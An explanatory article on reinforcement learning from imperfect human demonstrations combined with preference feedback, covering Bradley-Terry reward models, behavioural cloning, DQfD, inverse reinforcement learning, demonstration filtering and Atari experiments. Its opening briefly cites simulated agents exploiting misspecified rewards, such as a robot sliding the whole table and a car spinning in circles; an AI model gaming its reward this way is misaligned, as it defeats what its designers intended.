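# Learning from imperfect demonstrations when they conflict with preference feedback

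## What do demonstrations and preferences each tell a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns how to behave by acting and receiving rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards weighted somewhat less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

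All of this assumes that somebody has written down the reward, which is hard to do. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that was meant to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. People can instead convey the aim by showing the agent what to do (demonstrations) or by telling it which of two behaviours is better (preferences). Researchers have trained single agents on both signals, and developers of language models routinely do so. But the two signals can point to different behaviour when people make mistakes in their demonstrations, lack the skill to demonstrate well, or pursue a slightly different aim from the one they express when they judge.

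### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions by someone performing the task, for instance a person playing a video game or guiding a robot arm by remote control. The simplest way to use it is behavioural cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. The algorithm adjusts π so as to minimise

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

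where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of state and action. No reward appears in this formula, so the algorithm has no means of telling a good recorded action from a bad one.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations by assuming that they are good, or nearly good, under it, and then trains a policy on that reward. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, add the condition that only the demonstrations and similar behaviour should be near-optimal. Without this condition, a reward of zero everywhere would be a trivial solution, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

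Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this into a formula that many later papers share. They treat a demonstration ξ_D as a choice from the set Ξ of all trajectories the person could have performed:

$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}$$

Here r(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory, and β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow their reward. At β = 0, the person picks at random. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best trajectory. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that a demonstration in this limit amounts to a preference for the demonstrated trajectory over every alternative.

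The weakness is that nobody observes Ξ, the set of options the demonstrator had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about this set can spoil the inferred reward. For example, someone steering with a joystick that cannot make tight turns chooses from a smaller set of options than the formula includes.

### Learning from preferences

A preference is a judgement that one of two behaviours or answers is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed annotators pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. The annotators marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers used the remaining judgements to train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour and stands in for the true reward.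 They trained the agent's policy on those scores while annotators compared new clips of its behaviour.

To fit a reward model one has to assume something about how scores turn into choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r(A))}{\exp(r(A)) + \exp(r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

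The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 95% when A's is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss,

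$$L(r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big],$$

in which μ records the answer: (1, 0) if the annotator chose A, (0, 1) for B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the reward model gives A a 95% chance and the annotator does choose A, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If the annotator chooses B, it adds about 3.

The general form also includes the coefficient β, which multiplies the difference in reward, β(r(A) − r(B)). With a difference of 1, the clip with the higher reward is preferred 52% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 10. Many papers leave β out. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that this implicitly sets it to 1. The omission hardly matters with a single source of data and a reward that can take any scale, because doubling every reward and halving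 β leaves every predicted probability unchanged. It matters when demonstrations and preferences inform the same reward, because the ratio between their coefficients then determines how much each counts. Palan and colleagues therefore give each type of data its own β.

Preferences do not fully determine the reward either. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged, and according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the best-fitting reward is unique only once the reward of some reference action is known.

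The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues modified it to allow a 10% chance that an answer is random, because annotators still make errors even when one clip is far better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that teaching participants about a particular preference model shifted their answers towards it, which suggests that their choices would not quite have fit it without the teaching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many annotators' answers produces a single score that depends on whose comparisons are included and how the algorithm aggregates them, rather than a neutral "human preference".

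### How the two channels differ

A person can demonstrate a task only if they can do it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observe in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that comparing two attempts only requires judging the outcome. People can therefore rank behaviour that nobody can perform. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. It is hard to see how anyone could have produced that movement by steering the robot's joints by hand.

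Each preference answer, however, provides little information. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes that a choice between two options provides at most one bit, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate a few hundred bits per person per hour.

In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. Its unknown reward has three parts: keeping off the rug, not dirtying it, and reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it, and prefers the one around. This rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good, since both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out the same rewards, and also those under which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have stopped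 short of it.

Preferences also give information only about behavior the annotator sees. Early in training, the agent acts mostly at random, so its clips all look alike and the annotator has no meaningful choice to make. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is notoriously hard to explore, Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from preferences alone. Imitating a demonstration takes the agent straight to states that random exploration would probably never reach.

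In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations gave more information than comparisons at high β but less at low β, even when the simulated person was equally unreliable in both. A demonstrator chooses from an enormous set of possible demonstrations, so a careless choice will usually be uninformative. A comparison has only two options, and the algorithm can pick two for which even an unreliable answer helps. The value of a demonstration therefore depends on how good the demonstrator is and in what way they fall short.

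### Four kinds of imperfection

An imperfect demonstration is one that scores below the best achievable behaviour. There are at least four reasons why it might.

Random slips, where the person knows what to do but occasionally presses the wrong button, are the least harmful errors. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) simulates them by replacing the chosen action with a random one at fixed rates from 1% to 50%. Because slips don't favor any particular wrong action, the intended action remains the most common one in each state with enough recordings.

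Systematic bias pushes demonstrations in a consistent direction, so recording more of them makes the wrong pattern look more deliberate. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who care too little about later rewards (myopia), who attend to the most intense moment of an experience and neglect the rest (extremal bias), or who overrate the chance of a good outcome (optimism). They then treated each bias as ordinary noise by fitting β to the demonstrator's behaviour. This improved the inferred reward under myopia and extremal bias, though often well short of what a correct model of the bias achieved, and did not help under optimism. Bias in real people can also depend on the situation. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study by Kwon and colleagues (2020) in which people consistently took too much or too little risk, depending on the gains or losses at stake.

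Demonstrators may also lack skill, knowing what good behaviour looks like but being unable to produce it. In robotics the equipment is often the cause. Palan and colleagues describe noisy remote controls with fewer independent movements than the robot. *SynIL* (2026) adds fatigue and lapses of concentration during recording. Skill also varies between people, and some algorithms try to estimate it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) represents each demonstrator's expertise as a level between 0 and 1. When true levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all of them lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the error rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, and the initial scoring model rated poor demonstrations too highly.

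The last kind is a differing aim, where the demonstrator does exactly what they intend but the annotator wants something else. The two may even be the same person. Palan et al. and Bıyık et al. both cite a study by Basu et al. (2017), which found that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A person's demonstration may therefore match how they mean to drive and be imperfect only as an example of how they want the car to drive.

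*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) notes that human demonstrations tend to combine several distinct patterns of behaviour with irregular noise, which makes them harder to learn from than synthetic ones.

### When the two signals conflict

Demonstrations and preferences conflict when the reward that best explains the preferences ranks the demonstrated behaviour below an available alternative. In symbols, r̂(ξ) > r̂(ξ_D), where r̂ is that reward, ξ_D is the demonstrated behaviour, and ξ is some other trajectory the agent could carry out. Several rewards may fit the preferences equally well. The inequality should then hold for each of them, possibly with a different ξ, because the two signals are still compatible if any of these rewards ranks the demonstrated behaviour highest.

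Disagreement caused by noise shrinks as the data grow, but a conflict between demonstrations and preferences persists. If a driver clips the kerb in one run out of ten, that run ranks below a clean one, but the other nine still show clean driving, and "demonstrated behaviour" should mean what the recordings have in common. Likewise, one careless answer among hundreds of comparisons barely changes the fitted reward.

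Demonstrations that are merely incomplete do not conflict with preferences either. Bıyık and colleagues describe a person who teaches a car to merge by pulling in ahead of a few other vehicles. The car then meets an aggressive driver unlike any in the demonstrations. If the person now states a preference about how to handle aggressive drivers, that preference adds information the demonstrations lacked without contradicting them.

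In a made-up example simple enough to calculate with, a person's demonstrations conflict with their preferences. The person is teaching a delivery robot to carry parcels across a building by either a fast route or a slow one. They steer the robot through three demonstrations and take the slow route every time. Afterwards they watch four pairs of recordings, each pair showing one run by each route, and pick the fast route every time.

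If d is the reward of the fast route minus the reward of the slow one, the demonstrations alone would lead an algorithm to infer that d is negative, and the comparisons alone that it is positive. Suppose d is really 1 and each drive is a choice between just these two routes. With β = 1, the four answers have a probability of about 29% and the three slow drives about 2%. Raising β to 3 makes the answers more likely (82%) and the drives much less likely (about one in 9,000). If the steering was so unreliable that β = 0 for the drives, both routes are equally likely on each drive, and three slow drives have a probability of one in eight.

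Any of the four imperfections could explain those drives. The person may have missed the turning three times, overestimated the danger of a collision on the fast route, been unable to steer through a narrow door, or been in no hurry that day. The comparisons could instead be misleading, if the fast route runs through a crowded corridor and the clips were too short to show people jumping out of the way. The robot should take the fast route if its teacher could not steer through the door, but the slow one if its teacher was avoiding the crowd, and the three drives and four answers are the same in both cases.

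## Why do imperfect demonstrations hold an agent back?

Suppose the delivery robot's teacher was right in the four comparisons and wrong in the three drives, so the fast route is better but every recording shows the slow one. The harm depends on how the training algorithm uses the recordings. It can copy the recorded actions, penalise the agent for departing from them while it learns from reward, infer a reward function from them, or use them only as a starting point for exploration.

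### Cloning copies mistakes and adds new ones

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recorded actions, including the mistakes. If a driver takes a wrong turning in one run out of ten, the policy with the lowest loss also takes it one time in ten.

An agent trained to imitate demonstrations can perform worse than any of them. Many robot policies output a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, and are trained to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. The prediction that minimises this error is the mean of the recorded values. If one operator steers 30 degrees left around a pillar and another steers 30 degrees right, the mean is straight ahead, so the robot would hit the pillar.

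A cloned policy also makes mistakes of its own, and these compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in the states the demonstrator visits. If J is the expected total cost, π the cloned policy and π_D the demonstrator's, then

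$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_D) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

At each step, the policy has at most an ε chance of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to a state that appears in no recording, so the policy hasn't been trained to handle it. In the worst case, the policy then incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of the remaining steps, for a total of up to T. Over T steps, the expected loss is therefore at most T²ε. On a drive of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the average loss is 0.1 if each mistake spoils a single step, but about 5 if the policy never recovers from a mistake.

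Poor demonstrations increase both terms on the right. J(π_D) is the demonstrator's cost, which the policy inherits, and ε rises because hesitant or inconsistent actions are harder to predict.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to stop errors compounding. The cloned policy controls the machine, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the algorithm retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. This reduces the extra cost to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. u is small if the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if the demonstrator can't recover, in which case the extra cost again grows with T². DAgger still teaches the policy to act as the demonstrator would, so if the demonstrator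 prefers the slow route, the policy learns to prefer it too.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, with N demonstrations from someone who always acts the same way in the same state, cloning falls short of the demonstrator by at most about |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible states and H the number of steps. A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in H without further assumptions, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. DAgger does better only where the demonstrator can recover from mistakes.

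Continuous actions make compounding errors worse. A policy that chooses between left and right can match the demonstrator exactly, but one that sets a steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the demonstrator is faultless and the machine would settle by itself after a disturbance. In their proof, the recordings fit two different machines, and imitating the demonstrator on one of them destabilises the other. The result applies to any algorithm that learns only from the recordings and produces a smooth policy with little or no randomness. Using a policy that commits to several actions at a time can avoid the exponential growth, as can collecting demonstrations over a wide enough range of states. With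 discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, and Simchowitz and colleagues cite work by Foster and colleagues (2024) in which training with the usual log loss sometimes eliminates it.

### A permanent imitation loss competes with the reward

An agent that also learns from reward could in principle discover that its teacher was wrong. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined the two sources in an algorithm known as DQfD. The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. It then usually takes the action with the highest value. For states in the demonstrations, training adds a large-margin loss:

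$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_D, a)\big] - Q(s, a_D)$$

Here a_D is the demonstrated action, and the margin ℓ is zero for a_D and a fixed positive number for every other action. The loss is the highest sum of value and margin over all actions, minus the value of a_D. It is zero only when the value of a_D exceeds the value of every other action by at least the margin. Hester and colleagues used a margin of 0.8 and gave the loss a weight of 1.

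This loss corrects a problem with the recordings, which contain no data on actions the demonstrator never took. The network may assign those actions unrealistically high values, which training then spreads to earlier states. The loss pushes these values down, and removing it made the agent worse in both Atari games where Hester and colleagues tried this, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert*. But DQfD never deletes the demonstrations from its memory and keeps applying the loss to them throughout training. Like the behavioural cloning loss, this loss also does not depend on whether the demonstrated action turned out well or badly.

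The delivery robot shows how the loss competes with the reward. Let the slow route have a true value of 2.0 and the fast route 2.5, and let the margin be 1. Training also charges each learned value half its squared error, and λ is the weight of the imitation loss. The total to minimise is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_{\text{slow}} - 2.0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(q_{\text{fast}} - 2.5)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\; q_{\text{fast}} + 1 - q_{\text{slow}}).$$

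The last term is the large-margin loss for two actions. While the slow route leads by less than the margin, the term equals λ(q_fast + 1 − q_slow). Setting the derivatives of L to zero gives

$$q_{\text{slow}} - 2.0 - \lambda = 0, \qquad q_{\text{fast}} - 2.5 + \lambda = 0,$$

so the learned values are 2.0 + λ for the slow route and 2.5 − λ for the fast one. The slow route comes out ahead when 2.0 + λ > 2.5 − λ, that is, when λ exceeds 0.25.

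| λ | Learned value, slow route | Learned value, fast route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | fast |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | fast |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | either |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | slow |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 | slow |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.75 | slow |

At λ = 0.75, the slow route leads by exactly the margin, and a larger weight changes nothing more.

In general, if the demonstrated action is worse than the best one by Δ, the agent copies it once λ exceeds Δ/2. The size of the margin doesn't affect this threshold, only how far the values can drift from the truth. The agent therefore corrects any mistake that loses more than 2λ and copies all the smaller ones, which can add up. At λ = 0.25, if the demonstrator loses 0.4 at each of 100 steps, the agent loses 40 in total, although no single mistake is large enough to correct.

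The balance also depends on how often the agent trains on each kind of data. If the agent makes ten reward updates for every imitation update, the squared errors count ten times as much, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.25 to 2.5. DQfD adjusts the mixture during training by replaying experiences more often when it predicted them poorly, and by giving demonstrations extra priority.

The calculation assumes that the robot has tried both routes. If it has never driven the fast route, it has no reward data to keep q_fast near 2.5. Any λ above zero then pushes q_fast down to 1.0 or less, a full margin below q_slow. Since the robot usually takes the route with the higher value, it will rarely collect the data that would correct the error.

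Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using demonstrations from one person who played each game three to twelve times. Over the first million steps, DQfD beat a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the games. But over each agent's best stretch of three million steps, the agent without demonstrations was ahead in 22 games in the published scores, often narrowly. The largest gap was in *Video Pinball*, where it scored 101,340 and DQfD scored 19,123. The human player's best score in that game was 32,420.

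One would expect this pattern if the imitation loss helps early and holds the agent back later, but it doesn't prove it, because the two agents also differ in pre-training and regularisation. DQfD also scored lower in *Gravitar* (1,685 against 2,796). Bad demonstrations are very unlikely to be the reason there, since the demonstrator's lowest score, 2,950, beat both agents. The demonstrator's score isn't a limit on the agent's either, since DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 games.

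The reward in DQfD came from the games. Ibarz and colleagues used the same permanent loss with a reward model trained on preferences, so λ determines how large a difference in the annotators' judgements must be to outweigh the demonstration.

### Inverse reinforcement learning can make the mistake look right

Inverse reinforcement learning builds the teacher's mistake into the reward it infers. As before, let d be the reward of the fast route minus the reward of the slow one. If the algorithm assumes that every demonstration is optimal, three demonstrations of the slow route rule out every positive d, including the true value. The agent then learns to maximise a reward that rates the slow route at least as highly as the fast one.

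This strict assumption fails even when the demonstrator makes only occasional mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator takes the fast route nine times and misses the turning once. Both routes appear in the recordings, so both must be optimal, which is possible only if the difference between them, d, is 0. With enough contradictory demonstrations, the only reward that fits them all is the trivial one that makes all behaviour equally good.

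A finite rationality coefficient can account for random slips but not for consistent mistakes. With β = 1, the best fit to nine fast drives and one slow one is d = ln 9, or about 2.2, which correctly favours the fast route. But three slow drives are about 20 times as likely under a reward with d = −1 as under one with d = +1, and thirty are about ten trillion times as likely. Fitting β to the demonstrator's behaviour may help somewhat, as it did for some of the biases that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, but a single number for reliability can't represent the direction of an error.

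Learning a wrong reward also carries the mistake into new situations. Suppose a teacher demonstrates a five-minute route with no doors instead of a two-minute route through a narrow door. The algorithm assumes a penalty of one point per minute and an unknown penalty of b points per door. The slow route is optimal only if 5 ≤ 2 + b, so b must be at least 3. In another building, the robot will then accept detours of up to three minutes to avoid each narrow door. But the teacher may have avoided the door only because they couldn't steer through it with a joystick, even though the robot fits through easily. A cloned policy would repeat the mistake on the demonstrated route, but it has no general rule about doors to apply elsewhere.

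Inferring a reward does not prevent compounding errors either, unless the algorithm can also try actions in the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their exponential lower bound applies to inverse reinforcement learning from recordings alone.

### A poor starting policy narrows exploration

The mildest way to use demonstrations is to clone them once and then train on reward alone. Because the reward is correct and no imitation loss remains, the agent can in principle unlearn every mistake, but in practice the cloned policy influences what the agent observes during training.

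*Accelerating Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations via Policy Constraints and Q-Ensemble* (2023) describes this problem for simulated robots. A policy cloned from a roundabout path takes the agent along the same path, so its new experience comes mostly from states near that path. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the states that a cloned policy visited overlapped with those in the demonstrations. Further training on such data improves the agent's behaviour along the poor path but can keep it away from the states on a better path.

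A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the delivery robot has four actions at each junction and must take two particular turns in a row to get onto the fast route. A robot that acts at random takes both turns once in 16 attempts. A robot that follows the slow route and picks a random action 1% of the time, the rate used in DQfD, takes them once in 160,000. Starting from mediocre demonstrations can still help, though, if the journey requires so many correct actions that a robot acting at random would almost never arrive.

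The 2023 paper also reports that an agent starting from a cloned policy got sharply worse early in training in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Its value estimates were unreliable for actions missing from the demonstrations, and updates based on those estimates damaged the policy. This can happen even with good demonstrations, because they also leave most actions untried.

### How much the demonstrator's skill matters

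Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of skill on real people's demonstrations in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Researchers still use their published dataset, robomimic, to test ways of filtering demonstrations. Six operators controlled simulated robot arms with smartphones, each recording 50 demonstrations on most tasks. The researchers graded two of the operators as better, two as okay and two as worse. In the Square task, placing a square nut on a rod, the better pair averaged 185 steps and the worse pair 357.

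The researchers then trained policies on different subsets. Plain cloning chooses each action from the current observation alone. A second version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of recent observations. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the Square task and at Can, where the robot moves a drink can into a bin.

| Training data | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Square, plain | Square, with memory |
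|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the worse pair | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 from the okay pair | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 from the better pair | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 200 from better and worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 200 from better and okay | 90.7 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 74.0 |

Demonstrators' skill matters a great deal when the amount of data is the same. In Square, plain cloning succeeded more than twice as often with the better pair's demonstrations as with the worse pair's. Adding the worse pair's data to the better pair's lowered plain cloning's success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. One plausible explanation is that the policy with memory can use recent movements to identify which operating style it is reproducing, so it doesn't have to blend a quick operator's next action with a slow one's.

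Blending caused problems in these experiments. When the researchers replaced a policy that can represent several likely actions with one that predicts a single action, performance dropped on the six operators' data. In Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the success rate fell by 58% in relative terms.

Even the policy with memory did better in Square with fewer, higher-quality demonstrations. It reached 84.0% with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, but only 78.0% with 300 from the mixed group of six.

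These results come from only two people in each grade, so skill is hard to separate from personal style. The mixed sets are also twice as large as the single-pair sets, so differences in their results may not be due to quality alone. Every figure is the best success rate reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs, which overstates how well all the methods perform.

The same study included deliberately bad demonstrations. From each of 100 starting positions, an experienced operator placed the can correctly once and threw it out of the robot's reach once. Cloning with memory succeeded 70% of the time when trained on this data, although it had been nearly perfect with 100 good demonstrations alone. Three other algorithms also received a reward that marked which attempts had succeeded. This should have let them ignore the throws, but they succeeded only 6.0%, 44.7% and 75.3% of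 the time, so even with a correct reward, the algorithms of 2021 couldn't separate good demonstrations from bad ones.

### Scoring and filtering demonstrations

An obvious response is to discard bad demonstrations before training. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes quality-based scores, which depend on the demonstrations themselves, from utility-based scores, which depend on the data or policy one wants to improve.

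*Learning from the Best* (2026) scores the quality of demonstrations by their smoothness. It points out that cruder filters, which keep successful or short demonstrations, don't distinguish good successes from clumsy ones. It uses spectral arc length, a measure from rehabilitation medicine, where clinicians use it to assess how smoothly patients move. The measure is based on the frequencies in a movement's speed, because jerky motion contains more high frequencies. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that smooth demonstrations vary less in the action they show for a given state. A policy can predict such actions more accurately, which leaves smaller errors to compound.

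The choice of which demonstrations to remove matters as much as the number removed. In the Transport task, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations had a 16% higher success rate than one trained on all of them. On a real robot that pushed a block, using a related score for the shape of the path to select half the data gave a 20% improvement. Yet more data normally helps in such tasks. When Mandlekar and colleagues discarded a random half of their demonstrations, performance in Square and Transport fell substantially, although a fifth of the data was enough for 75% to 100% success in easier tasks.

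Utility scores often rely on influence functions, which estimate how training on one example changes the policy's error on another. The usual formula is

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

where z is a training example, z′ a held-out example, L the loss, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive number means that giving z more weight would increase the error on z′, so z is a candidate for removal. The advantage is that one doesn't have to retrain the policy once for each demonstration.

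*Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores each recorded action by its largest benefit to any held-out example. Averaging the benefit across examples would undervalue an action that shows how to grip a handle, since it is irrelevant to most other moments of the task. The largest gains in success rate over filters that compare states and actions directly were 23.2% in robomimic and 30.0% on real robots. These results don't show how much the method improves on keeping all the data.

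*CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how demonstrations affect the return a policy achieves when it runs, instead of its error on recorded actions. This can expose demonstrations that look competent but teach the policy the wrong behavior. In a bookshelf task on a real robot arm, the researchers aimed to remove recordings in which an irrelevant feature of the scene happened to coincide with an action. For the image-based policies in robomimic, they scored the demonstrations but did not retrain on the filtered sets because of the computation required.

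*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) compares such scores by removing demonstrations one at a time and tracking the average quality of the rest. In Can and Square, its own score stayed closer to the ideal order of removal than *CUPID* and another method, DemInf. The researchers also tested filtering where data is scarce. Participants, including older adults, steered a robot arm to open a microwave. For each person, the researchers fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy, π0.5, once on all of that person's demonstrations and once on the best 60%. With only 20 runs per policy, the two success rates for one person would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the test could miss a moderate benefit or harm.

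The effect of filtering also depends on the learner. Removing the worse pair's data from the mixed Square set would raise plain cloning's score by 12 points but lower the score of the policy with memory by about 7.

More fundamentally, most of these scores cannot detect when the teacher is aiming for the wrong thing. The three slow drives may be smooth, and they are consistent with one another. If the held-out examples come from the same teacher, an influence score will rate the slow drives as helpful and a stray fast one as harmful. Detecting the mistake requires independent evidence of what the person wants, such as a measured return or a preference.

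### When weaker data helps

Weaker demonstrations can be useful because faultless ones cover so few situations. An expert driver never drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings don't show how to steer away from it. A policy cloned from them then has no example to follow if it drifts even slightly.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to fill this gap. While the expert controls the machine, the researchers add random noise to each action before the machine carries it out. The noise pushes the machine off course, and the expert steers it back. The recording contains the action the expert intended, without the noise. The executed runs are worse than runs without noise, but every recorded action is a good response to the state in which it occurs.

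Cloning an equal mixture of clean and noisy runs provably avoids exponential growth of the error if the expert's own control is stable and both the policies and the machine's responses are smooth. The bound on the error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The clean runs are necessary because noise shifts the machine away from the path it should normally follow, so a policy trained only on noisy runs has no exact examples of that path.

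The effect of imperfect demonstrations depends on which actions are recorded. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose actions range from −1 to 1, Zhang and colleagues added noise of about 0.4 to each component of the action. Cloning the intended actions improved the policy, but cloning the noisy actions the robot carried out was, in their word, "catastrophic". The behaviour in the two datasets is equally noisy, so a filter that ranked runs by return would have removed the helpful data along with the harmful.

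Human demonstrations don't include a separate record of what the demonstrator intended, so mistakes stay in the data next to their corrections. The mistakes may still be worth keeping for the sake of those corrections. The worse operators in robomimic took longer but finished the task. An operator who misses a grasp and tries again records a bad action, but also a recovery that a better operator would not have needed to show. These recoveries could be why the worse operators' data helped the policy with memory, though Mandlekar and colleagues did not test this explanation. The throws in the can experiment offered no such benefit, because the operator threw the can out of reach and never showed a recovery.

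## What happened when demonstrations and preferences trained the same agent?

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games using only demonstrations and preferences, without access to the score. Overall, using both signals worked better than using either alone. But in *Enduro*, a racing game, agents that had demonstrations did worse than agents that didn't.

### The training procedure

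The demonstrations were the ones Hester and colleagues had used for DQfD. An expert game tester had played between three and nine episodes of each of the nine games. Training then went as follows:

1. The agent trained on the demonstrations alone, using the large-margin imitation loss.
2. The agent played the game, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
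3. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the agent on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the model.
4. The agent played for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. Between rounds, the annotator compared new clips and the researchers updated the reward model.

As in DQfD, the demonstrations and the imitation loss, with its weight of 1, stayed in place throughout training.

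In most runs, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. Such synthetic labels take little effort to produce and contain no mistakes. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and the researchers also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. They assumed a person could make 750 comparisons an hour, so the full schedule would take a person about nine hours. The *Enduro* demonstrations took about 47 minutes to record.

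Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups: imitation only, preferences only, both signals, and both signals with "autolabels". An autolabel is a comparison that a program fills in without asking anyone. The program matches each of the 1,000 clips in the initial 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better, which adds 1,000 comparisons to the 6,800.

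An autolabel is a guess about what an annotator would have answered. It is wrong whenever the agent did something useful in its clip and the demonstrator did not, which is more likely with a worse demonstrator. Autolabels use only clips from the start of training, so none ranks the demonstrator above the fully trained agent. But they stay in the reward model's training data until the end of training, when they make up about 13% of it.

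### The scores

The table shows average scores after training with all 6,800 comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tabulated preferences-only scores for just six of the games.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Both signals, with autolabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
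| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | – | 3,000 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | – | 52,000 |
| *Q\*bert* | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

The agents in the final column had both demonstrations and autolabels, while those in the column before it had neither, so the table alone can't show which made the difference. Each set-up also had only three runs, and the scores vary a lot. With preferences only, the agents scored 7,800 in *Q\*bert* after 3,400 comparisons but 5,800 after 6,800 comparisons. Additional correct labels should not make an agent worse, so a gap of 2,000 points in this game may well be luck.

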